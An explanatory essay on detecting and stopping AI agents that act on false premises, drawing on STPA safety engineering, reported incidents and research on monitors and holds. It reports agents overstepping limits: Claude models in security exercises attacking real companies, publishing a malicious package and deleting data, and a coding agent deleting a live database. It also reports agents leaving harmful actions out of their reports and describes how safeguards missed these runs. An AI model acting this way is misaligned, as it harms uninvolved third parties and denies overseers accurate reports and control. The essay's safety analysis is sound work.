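# Stopping autonomous agents that act on a mistaken understanding of their situation

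## What a mistaken agent is, and what it takes to stop one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions as well as producing text. Agents edit software, answer mail, query databases and, in some laboratories, operate instruments. An agent can follow its instructions faithfully and still do damage because it misunderstands its situation. Preventing that damage requires safeguards outside the agent that detect the error and stop the action in time.

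Suppose an engineer at an online shop tells the shop's agent to clear the test folder before the next trial run. The folder is called "orders-test", and it held invented orders until three weeks ago, when a colleague connected it to the live site. The agent lists the contents, finds several thousand orders with names, addresses and this morning's date, and writes that the sample data look realistic. It then deletes them, exactly as the engineer asked.

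The text in this story came from a language model, which by itself can only write. The harness is the software around the model that passes it information and carries out or refuses its requests. Each request for an action, such as listing the folder or deleting the files, is a tool call. What the model wrote while working out what to do, including the remark about realistic data, is its visible reasoning, or chain of thought. A careful operator would also run a monitor, a program or second model that reads the agent's activity and flags or blocks what looks wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, describes the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. The system's behaviour depends on the combination, so the same model in a harness that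 could not delete files would have written the same wrong sentence without causing harm.

That wrong sentence is a false premise, a belief that an action depends on and that gets the situation wrong. "Belief" here describes only observable behaviour and self-reports, as such words do in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026).

Safety engineers knew about this problem before language models existed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in complex systems, calls anything that makes decisions and acts on something else a controller. A controller relies on a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that this picture is imperfect and may be wrong. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI, lists an incorrect process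 model among the causes of loss, along with missing feedback and bad decision rules. A hazard can therefore arise without any component malfunctioning. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an AI system may create a hazard even when it operates exactly as its training shaped it.

### Four things an agent can be wrong about

The shop's agent was wrong about its environment. It mistook a live system for a test because of a folder's name, so checking the name again could not have exposed the error. The agent could have discovered it by checking the site's routing configuration, or by looking again ten minutes later to see whether new orders had arrived.

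In another version of the story, the folder really is a test folder, but two folders on different servers have the same name, and the agent opens the wrong one. Or the request comes from a chat account that has the engineer's name but isn't hers. These are errors of identity, in which the agent is wrong about which system or person it is dealing with. The agent can't tell the folders apart by their contents, since both hold invented orders. It can check for either error by comparing a unique identifier, such as a server address or an authenticated login, with the one the task requires. Shapira and colleagues let twenty researchers probe a group of agents for two weeks, and one of their eleven case studies concerns someone posing as an agent's owner. They warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority.

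In a third version, the folder is the right one and holds only test data, but the payments team owns it and is halfway through its own trial. The agent's credentials let it delete the files, but they don't give it permission to. The scope of a task is the set of systems, data and people that the agent has permission to act on. In Zhu and Cai's notation, scope is a fact about U, the delegator, and the agent can't discover it by inspecting E. The agent needs a list that someone wrote in advance, or an answer from a person entitled to give one. Without either, it may decide the scope itself. In an example from *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), a user asks an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent takes this as an instruction to pay overdue tickets.

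Finally, the agent may have the right folder, server and permission but not know that a nightly job copies every change in the folder, including deletions, to the live site. This is a mistake about consequences, and the way to check for it is a dry run that lists what would change, or a search for whatever depends on the folder. Shapira and colleagues observed a real error of this kind. A researcher who did not own the agent asked it to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting mail, so it decided to reset its local mail setup. It asked for confirmation first, but from the researcher, who had no authority over the mailbox. After the reset, it reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and the owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

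One check does not replace another. Even if a harness proves that a folder is a test folder, that does not establish who owns the folder or what depends on it.

### Mistake, wrong goal or manipulation

An agent with the wrong goal may also delete orders it knows are live, because it gives more weight to emptying the folder than to the customers. In other cases, an outsider may have planted the text that misled the agent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, sorts such cases by what the system and the user knew. In a mistake, the system causes harm without realising it. For example, an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, and causes an outage. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and in misuse, the user is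 the adversary.

*ManagerBench* (2025) gives a fairly clear example of wrong priorities. It had people and language models rate which of two options was more harmful on a seven-point scale, where a low score meant that the option serving the operational goal was much more harmful. People averaged 2.14, and the models averaged between 1.07 and 2.99. The models judged the harm about as people did, but many still chose the harmful option, so better information about the harm would not have stopped them.

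Manipulation overlaps with error, since an attacker often works by supplying a false premise. It differs in that the attacker will try something else if the first attempt fails. Ordinary faults can also cause an agent to act wrongly without any attacker. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) examines how agents trained to be helpful respond to errors in their environment, and describes them drifting into unguided exploration that includes harmful actions. *The Shadow Self* (2026) excludes both attackers and faulty components and asks whether a reliable agent given harmless input still takes risky actions. It describes this kind of misalignment as much harder to detect.

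In principle, a mistake can be told apart from a wrong goal by correcting the agent's premise and seeing whether its action changes. Researchers do something close to this by resampling, which means restarting a recorded run from a chosen point, often with one detail changed. A shop whose agent has just deleted its orders has only that one run to go on. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects incidents from actual use, instructs its classifier to assume ordinary error when in doubt, but still calls the boundary between poor instruction-following and different goals "inherently blurred". *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses the agent's visible reasoning to judge whether the agent intended the harm.

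That works only as far as the reasoning can be trusted. Claude models attacked real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which an agent must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. In July 2026 Anthropic, their developer, attributed the attacks to a "false belief" about what was in scope. After resampling and other tests, it backed away from that explanation and instead diagnosed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to support continuing with the task. A post on the LessWrong forum, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, had already objected that there is no reliable science for determining what a model believes at a given moment.

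Biased reasoning is hard to classify in any scheme that sorts failures by what the agent knows. Shah and colleagues define "knowing" so broadly that misalignment includes some cases where training led a model to "honestly believe" that a harmful action was good. They also leave mistakes out of their plan, arguing that ordinary safety engineering handles mistakes well and that mistakes are less likely to cause severe harm. That may be right about honest mistakes, but it is less reassuring if some apparently honest mistakes come from biased reasoning.

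The right repair depends heavily on whether the agent is confused or misaligned. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests a public server that an agent must query before any offensive step to find out whether it is on the open internet. The commenter concedes that this would help a confused agent but do almost nothing about a misaligned one, which can ignore the answer. A block in the harness does not depend on the agent's cooperation, although an agent with a wrong goal may look for a way around it. An action can therefore be stopped simply because nobody has confirmed the premise it rests on.

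### The five parts of an intervention

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the STPA scheme, in which feedback from a process to its controller and control actions from the controller to the process help keep the system safe. When the controlled process is itself an agent, the scheme has five functions. Something must notice the error. Someone or something must decide what to do about it, and must have the authority to decide. There must also be a means of stopping the agent and a safe state to stop it in. One program can cover several of these functions. For example, a harness rule that blocks any deletion of more than a hundred files covers noticing, deciding and stopping in a single step, on authority that the shop gave it in advance.

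If the deletion goes unnoticed while everyone who could have acted is asleep or busy elsewhere, the shop learns of it from its customers. Victims of real incidents can also fail to notice them. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that the company disclosed its incidents on 30 July, that the earliest then known dated from April 2026, and that the two victims it had managed to reach had detected nothing. Two rates describe how well a monitor detects bad actions. Its miss rate is the share of bad actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good actions it flags. A high false-alarm rate can undo the benefit of a low miss rate, because people get used to warnings. Zhu and Cai list habituation and rubber-stamping among the ways human approval fails.

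Suppose the monitor does flag the deletion, but at two on Sunday morning, in a channel that nobody reads before Monday. The shop has detected the deletion, but nobody has decided whether to stop it. Or suppose the night engineer reads the message and can see that the orders are real, but the agent belongs to another department, whose rules forbid anyone else to interrupt a release. She has correctly decided that the deletion should be stopped, but she needs an overseer, the person or body with authority to interrupt the agent. The deletion continues while she looks for a phone number.

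The overseer picks up and says stop. The engineer presses the button, but it only closes the chat window, and a background job that the agent started earlier keeps deleting. Zhu and Cai warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. Even a button that works may be pressed too late. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes control actions with the wrong timing or duration as especially hard to deal with, because people and AI systems can work at very different speeds. A hold avoids this problem because it is a rule that an action may not run until it has passed a check or been approved. If the human is slow to respond, the shop loses an hour but keeps its orders.

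If the engineer stops the deletion halfway, the shop may hold payments for orders that no longer exist, and its checkout page may fail for the next customer. A stopped agent is in a safe state when people can leave it, and the systems it was changing, as they are without further harm. The lack of a safe state does harm even before the stop, because an overseer who expects an interruption to break the site will put it off. A safe state can still let the agent do some work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that when a model's abilities or autonomy outgrow its safeguards, the system should detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or confine the model to what the existing ones can cover. The shop, for example, could let the agent keep reading data but take away its ability to delete it.

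### Why the agent will not ask for help

A mistaken agent usually does not detect its own mistake. Stopping it would take much less effort if it did, since the agent is present at every step. When an agent wrongly writes "the sample data look realistic", nothing in those words marks them as false, and its next step builds on them. Shapira and colleagues place the agents they studied at the third of six levels of autonomy, meaning that they can carry out sub-tasks alone but lack the self-model needed to recognise reliably when a task exceeds their competence and a human should take over.

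Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured agents' overconfidence in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave 100 software-repair tasks to agents built on three models, since superseded, and asked other agents built on the same models to estimate the chance of success before, during and after the work. Agents that reviewed the finished work predicted 77% success for Gemini 3 Pro, whose true rate was 22%. They predicted 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, against a true rate of 35%, and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, against 27%. Seeing the solution could make an estimate less accurate. In one case, an agent that had only read the task correctly named the main risk and estimated a 45% chance of success. The solution looked plausible but failed, and an agent that reviewed it had estimated 82%.

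An overseer also cannot rely on a drop in the agent's confidence as a warning. Confidence fell during the work in most GPT runs and nearly all Claude runs, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found instead that several leading models grew more overconfident as a task went on. It also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but the estimates were wrong, which helps explain why agents act mistakenly.

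An agent's explanation of an action repeats the mistake behind it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) interprets its results as showing that an agent committed to an action has an incentive to justify it rather than criticise it. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that agents often trust the output of their tools blindly. A second opinion helps less than one would hope. When Kaddour and colleagues compared the three models' forecasts before the work began, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Zhu and Cai explain more generally that a critic is not an external check if it sees the same misleading context as the agent. The shop's monitor has this problem because it too reads about sample data in a test folder.

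Telling reviewers to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced the share of failing tasks they confidently approved from 72% to 45%. Training may help more. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its confidence at each step and scored that confidence against how the whole episode ended. The chance that a step from a successful run received more confidence than a step from a failed one rose from near 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three test environments.

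That is a real improvement in predicting task failure, though the result comes from one small model in environments where the experimenter knows which runs succeeded. It would not have caught the shop's agent. The engineer asked for an empty folder and the folder is empty, so high confidence in success would have been well calibrated. Whether the orders were real is a separate question, and the answer was in the site's routing configuration, which nothing prompted the agent to open. The harness has to check that configuration even when the agent shows no doubt.

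## How a false belief survives the evidence against it

The only sign that the shop's agent was wrong was that morning's date on the orders, which the agent took to mean that the sample data was realistic. Claude models made the same kind of mistake in the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, despite having far more evidence that they were wrong, in runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in July, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth in September. All four took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by one outside company, Irregular. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable, and neither company knew. The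 prompts did not list the systems in scope. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the suspicious ones, and found no other case as serious.

### Four incidents

Mythos 5's task was to break into a fictional company, and it correctly recognised that the company was simulated. By its thirtieth action it had found credentials inside the exercise that gave it a way to reach the real internet, but it kept treating everything there as part of the simulation. A document in the exercise mentioned a piece of software that staff would install from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The software did not exist, so the model decided to publish a malicious package under that name.

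The registry's sign-up page had protection against bots. At action 81 the model wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Its reasons were that it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, and that the systems gave the year as 2026. The certificates and the date were both genuine. A model's knowledge ends at some point in its training, so the true date can look fake to it. In one of Anthropic's later tests, a model argued that it was really 2025 and that certificates on the real internet would show that year.

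Mythos 5 then spent most of the run trying to open an account. It tried one email provider after another, looked for a phone number, and briefly looked for money to pay for one. Anthropic thinks an exercise is unlikely to include such steps, but the model had an explanation for each. It supposed that there might be simulated text-message services and that the payment processor might have a button for pretend payments. Around action 1,400 it published the package, and fifteen outside machines installed it. The model described the scanners that did so as a realistic simulation.

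Anthropic believes that all fifteen machines belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The run ended when the session timed out, while the model was preparing another malicious package. The model had never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Five times it had written that its next step would work either way, though never when it was considering a harmful action.

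An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, reached the public internet while looking for its target machine, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model ran tests and wrote about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on whether what it had found was real. One certificate issuer's digital fingerprint exactly matched the published one, which pointed to the real internet. But a well-known public storage area was missing, and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

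That conclusion then influenced how the model interpreted other machines it found on the network near its lost target. It took them for targets set up for other competitors, but they belonged to unrelated organisations. The model tried to get into several and succeeded with one. Several hundred actions after it began, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped, though Anthropic's replays suggest the stop was lucky.

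Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. Its task was to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, it attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched more widely and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It wrote, with some surprise, that the website was real and reachable, and it later counted 433 user records and called them real users. It continued because it reasoned that a company with the right name that was reachable from the exercise network must be part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted an account, and it stopped only when the company's server no longer responded.

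In three other runs of the same exercise, the model attacked the same company. In all four runs, it identified the system as real at some point but never stopped for that reason. When Anthropic paused the recorded run and asked the model what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that the system belonged to a real company unconnected to the exercise. When asked who had authorised the access and whether the permission covered a real company's live system, it acknowledged every time that it had no such permission.

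The fourth incident is the oldest, from January 2026, and Anthropic has studied it in less depth. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model understood that the task had become impossible and issued the command to abort, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it explored, found a way out to the internet and came across a machine that belonged to a third party. It noticed that the machines around it had all started at the same time and took this as a sign of a freshly deployed exercise.

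In 87% of its reasoning passages, this model referred to the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise, and in about 1% it raised the possibility that they belonged to someone outside it. It never described its environment as a simulation. It gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

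The four models were mistaken about different things. Mythos 5 and the internal model were wrong about their environment, while Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 were mainly wrong about scope. Opus 4.7 had already written down that the company's website was on the real internet, so proof of this would have given it no new information.

### The same evidence without the history

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 had been unable to tell a real system from a simulated one. It showed the run's tool outputs, the text returned after each action, one at a time to separate copies of the model without the preceding history, and asked whether each was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly judged only three outputs, about 1%, to be real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation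 and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

For the internal model, Anthropic used only the stretch in which the model was debating whether it was on the real internet or in a simulation. Separate copies of the model classified 66% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet. In its own reasoning, the model had classified 31% as pointing to the real internet, 38% as pointing to a simulation, and most of the rest as ambiguous.

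Part of the gap comes from the method. The copies were answering a direct question, while the model in the run was free to ignore it. The copies also lacked the briefing. Designers of security exercises include realistic details on purpose, so a model that judged by appearances alone would raise false alarms in a genuine simulation. But Mythos 5 explicitly described most of the outputs as simulated rather than ignoring them, while copies of the same model, without the history, mostly read them as real.

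A second reader can therefore be another copy of the agent's model rather than a more capable one, as long as it sees the raw outputs without the agent's commentary and someone asks it the question.

A model's answers about its situation can also change during a run. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 recording at many points and asked the model, with its history intact, whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the decision to publish the package, the model acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went out, even though the evidence of real effects had grown. Whether or not those answers were sincere, an overseer who first asked at action 1,000 would have received far more reassurance than one who asked at action 75.

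Long histories sometimes have to be condensed into a summary so that the model can keep working, but this can't be relied on to weaken an old conclusion. The history was summarized twice in this run. The acknowledgements fell to near zero after the first summary, then rose to about 40% after the second.

Agents on ordinary tasks also overlook evidence that they are wrong. In one recorded run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply, even though two of the observations it received showed the mistake.

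*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which retells that case, also examines 95 other failed runs in detail. The runs came from two public collections and six multi-agent systems, and mostly involved question answering and programming. For each run, a Claude model read the full record and identified the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. It then noted whether anything contradicted that error before the symptom, the point at which the agents gave a wrong final answer or the run ended.

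In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), there was evidence that contradicted the false belief. In 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the error arose. Agents acted on the contradicting evidence in 7 of the 68 runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on unchanged. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

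An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the erroneous state, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the agents soon got stuck again in a slightly different way.

The sample contains only failures and leaves out every run in which an agent saw the contrary evidence and recovered, so seven out of 68 is not the rate at which agents in general use such evidence. The study is better evidence about how failures unfold than about how common they are. Wang and colleagues also have no measure of how far human annotators would agree with the Claude model. In the 88 runs where they could compare its results with older human labels, the model placed the start of the error within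 one step of the labelled start 59% of the time. In 55% of the 29 Magentic-One runs, a crash meant that the harness, rather than an agent, produced the final answer.

### What keeps a false premise in place

In three of Anthropic's incidents, the model turned to outsiders after losing its target or failing to get what it needed from the target. The case of Mythos 5 is less clear, since Anthropic thinks planting a package may have been the intended solution. Even then, the model was unable to take the step its plan required for more than a thousand actions.

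*Agent Meltdowns* measures how an ordinary error affects agents that nobody is attacking or trying to mislead. The experimenters gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address, and put one error in the way. They used seven kinds: a missing file, missing supporting software, a refused permission, a protected file, a dead link, a page that loaded only in part, and a server that rejected repeated requests. Every scenario had an error-free version for comparison.

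In 1,297 of the 2,000 runs with an error (64.9%), the agent took at least one action that the study rated medium or high in severity. There was only one such action in 406 successful runs without an error. Agents left about half of these actions out of their final reports. Giving the models more time to think did not help.

The severity scale can include an unrequested email, or advice to a user to loosen a file's permissions, as well as bypassing an access control, so 64.9% is not a rate of attacks. A language model did the grading, although it agreed with human experts on the type of behaviour in 96.5% of the cases they compared. Not all of these agents misunderstood their situation, since many knew that the file was missing and looked for it in places they should not have.

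An obstacle can also create a false premise. One agent was asked to analyse a data file but received a web page instead. Although the first characters of the response showed this, the agent forced the page's code into a table and reported findings about a dataset it had never obtained.

In Anthropic's incidents, the briefing made matters worse because it gave the agent a way to explain away contrary evidence. If an agent has no internet access, anything that looks like the internet must be a copy, and each realistic detail shows only how good the copy is. A perfect simulation would produce the same observations as the real thing, so no single observation can rule it out. But the evidence should have added up, because a simulation that includes email providers, phone services, payment processors and bot protection is much less likely than one that includes only a fake website. Mythos 5 never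 reconsidered its conclusion as the list grew. Anthropic adds that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure.

Agents can mislead one another in the same way. In 13 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error arose before the work began. In 10 of these, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents doing the work never saw the real question.

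An agent can misunderstand its situation even without a false statement about internet access. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately switched internet access on, and Mythos 5 still took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute found that the model often treated real targets as simulated in its reasoning, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

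The early Opus 4.6 correctly decided to give up but couldn't. *Agent Meltdowns* describes a similar case from a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8. An agent ran into a blocked web address, worked out what the block covered, wrote up its findings and halted. A setting that keeps the agent going until it reaches the user's goal then sent it back to work. It got around the block and kept searching for a dataset that had never existed. Across the pilot's 80 runs, the experimenters counted 52 medium- or high-severity behaviours with that setting on and 39 with it off.

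Anthropic tested the value of an exit more directly by replaying the internal model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, as long as it gave a valid reason. In replays that started when the model found its target dead, it always gave up within four turns. In replays that started later, when the model had begun to build a theory of where it was and was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

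A drawback of offering an exit is that models also give up on tasks they could finish. Of the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, 18.6% involved a made-up excuse to stop. Anthropic had left out some exercises designed to teach limits, such as rewarding the model for accepting that a task was impossible, because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It now calls the omission a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

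An agent that has already acted on a false belief is harder to correct. The internal model had treated the replica theory as settled before it encountered its neighbours on the network. Mythos 5 had taken over a thousand actions trying to publish its package by the time the scanners installed it. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues on a course mainly because it is already on it. That would also help explain why agents so often changed their plans but kept the old belief in the runs that Wang and colleagues read.

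Seven runs without a comparison group cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. The evidence is strongest for the effect of an obstacle, because *Agent Meltdowns* compared the same tasks with and without one. The evidence for the effect of an exit comes from replays of a single run. The evidence for the effect of the briefing is mainly the models' own reasoning and Anthropic's remark in July that a prompt that clearly stated the scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

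Newer models behave better in Anthropic's tests, but they can still act on the belief that their environment is simulated. When Anthropic rebuilt the capture-the-flag scenario as a real simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in a different test, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its permitted area in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5.

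That test measures whether a model crosses a boundary, not whether it understands its situation. The same article reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated. That suspicion is correct in a test, but in ordinary use it would be the same false premise that Mythos 5 held.

### Looking for contradicted premises

A detector that looks for forbidden acts is of little use in a capture-the-flag exercise, where breaking into systems is the assignment. Anthropic ran two existing safeguards over the recordings of the first three incidents, including a set of filters that block hacking in its public models. The filters reacted to the opening instructions, before the model had done anything, and flagged more than 40% of the turns in each recording. They would have prevented the incidents but also the legitimate exercises, so Anthropic leaves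 them off in such tests.

The other safeguard came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It checks each proposed action for danger and for a mismatch with what the user is likely to want, and it was instructed to allow intended capture-the-flag activity. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked too much like a normal exercise. The same commands might have been acceptable against another competitor's practice machine. They were wrong because this machine belonged to someone outside the exercise, which a list of forbidden commands would not show.

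A detector can look for evidence that contradicts an agent's beliefs only if somebody has written down what the agent's actions depend on. For Mythos 5 the list could have been short: the network has no connection to the internet, and every machine on it belongs to the exercise. The detector would compare each tool output with those two statements. When an outside website responded at action 30, the detector could have reported a conflict without working out whether the website was real. Either the briefing was wrong or the exercise contained a copy of the internet that the briefing had left out, and the people running the exercise could have determined which.

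The detector should also count the odd outputs that the agent explains away. One may be a quirk of the environment, and an agent that halted at every quirk would finish very little. Dozens, each with its own excuse, are a stronger reason to stop. The count has to be kept outside the agent because the agent treats each excuse as settled and moves on. The detector should also flag a remark that the next step will work "simulated or real", since it shows that the agent is proceeding without having settled which is true.

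A check after an alarm should establish whether the agent's premise has changed. The runs with replans show that a new plan is not enough. If the shop's agent responds to a warning by archiving the orders instead of deleting them, it still believes they are invented and will start the next task from the same mistake.

According to the annotations by Wang and colleagues, an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 runs, whereas restoring the agent's own state to an earlier point would have been enough in 35. These are rough judgements about recordings, and nobody has rerun the agents with such a judge in place. In 27 of the runs, nothing in the record contradicted the error before the symptom appeared, so the detector would have had to check the premise against the environment itself to find a contradiction.

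## Deciding which actions must wait for a check

Checking a premise against the environment takes time, and an agent on a long task may make more than a thousand tool calls, most of them harmless. So whoever deploys the agent has to decide which actions can run immediately and which must wait for a check.

The agent shouldn't decide during a task which actions must wait for a check, because it would judge each action by what it already believes. The shop's agent believed it was clearing out sample data, so it would have classed the deletion as harmless.

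Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents stay within their permission when nothing forces them to. The researchers, most of them at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. For each task, they defined what counted as finishing and which actions exceeded the user's permission. In one task, the agent may look up an error on a programming forum but may not post there from the user's account. The agent was able to take the forbidden actions, but it could always finish the task by permitted means. Four models attempted every task in three harnesses, at two levels of reasoning effort.

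The agents exceeded their permission in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations of model, harness and effort, and extra reasoning made no overall difference. Agents weren't clearly more careful when the stakes were higher. In 91 pairs of tasks, they took the forbidden action in 17.9% of runs when it would directly harm safety or privacy and in 20.8% when it wouldn't, a gap that could easily be chance.

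The 19.2% figure is not the rate for ordinary work, because the tasks came from situations that had already tempted an agent. It also counts only violations the designers specified in advance. It does not distinguish agents that misunderstood their permission from agents that disregarded it, though a hold would stop both.

### Sorting the actions

The operator should first list every action the agent can take that affects the outside world. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) calls such an inventory the provider's foundational compliance task, and the same list can be used here. For each action, the operator should ask whether anyone can undo it, what it affects beyond the agent's own workspace, how soon harm would begin, and which unverified assumption it depends on.

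Some actions are easier to reverse than others. One engineer might restore deleted data in a minute, or the data might be lost until the hosting company can restore it on Monday, if it kept a copy. An agent's reach matters even when it only reads, because no one can reverse a disclosure. In one of the runs that Zhang and colleagues describe, an agent had to find a sales target in its workspace, but it searched elsewhere and opened a private finance file. The speed of an action matters relative to how long people take to notice it, since a monitor that raises an alarm after a minute can't prevent harm that takes seconds.

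The table applies these questions to some actions that a shop's agent might take.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Time until harm | Premise to verify | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the agent's own copy of the code | Yes, in seconds | Own workspace | None until someone adopts the edit | None worth a check | Run |
| Open a folder of staff records | No | Other people's data | Immediate | The task covers these records | Hold, or give no access |
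| Change a price on the live site | The price, but not every sale made at it | Customers | Minutes | Right product and amount | Check automatically and keep the old price |
| Email 5,000 customers | No | Customers | Seconds | The text and the list are final | Hold for a person |
| Delete a storage volume | Only from a separate backup | Everything that uses the volume | Seconds | Nothing live depends on it | Hold, then delay |
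| Disable a leaked password | Yes, by issuing a new one | Services that use it | Waiting is the greater danger | It is the leaked one | Run after a quick automatic check |

The operator should sort actions by their effects, because a tool's name reveals little about what an action will do. Deleting a file is harmless in a scratch folder but can do serious damage elsewhere. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that two ways of acting can look equally capable yet differ in how far damage spreads and how easily people can inspect or reverse it. A single shell command can replace dozens of clicks, so one error can do more damage, although a single click can also confirm a deletion.

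General-purpose tools are the hardest to classify. A "run a command" call could belong in any row of the table, so the harness has to check what the command would do and which credentials it would use. If an action fits no category, the harness should hold it until someone has classified it.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tries out changes before they go live. It ran into a credential that didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud host Railway.

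The agent needed a credential to do this. In a file unrelated to its task, it found a token, a string of characters that works like a password. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the service instructions. The API had no confirmation step, and the volume was gone nine seconds later.

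When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't read Railway's documentation or checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one at least identifies an assumption that a check could have tested. The agent also acknowledged a written rule against running destructive commands without being asked.

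Press reports disagree about the agent's task. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent was optimising infrastructure and misread a command to clean up unused resources. Crane's post mentions no such command. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also says that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it chose deletion as a step towards fixing something unrelated.

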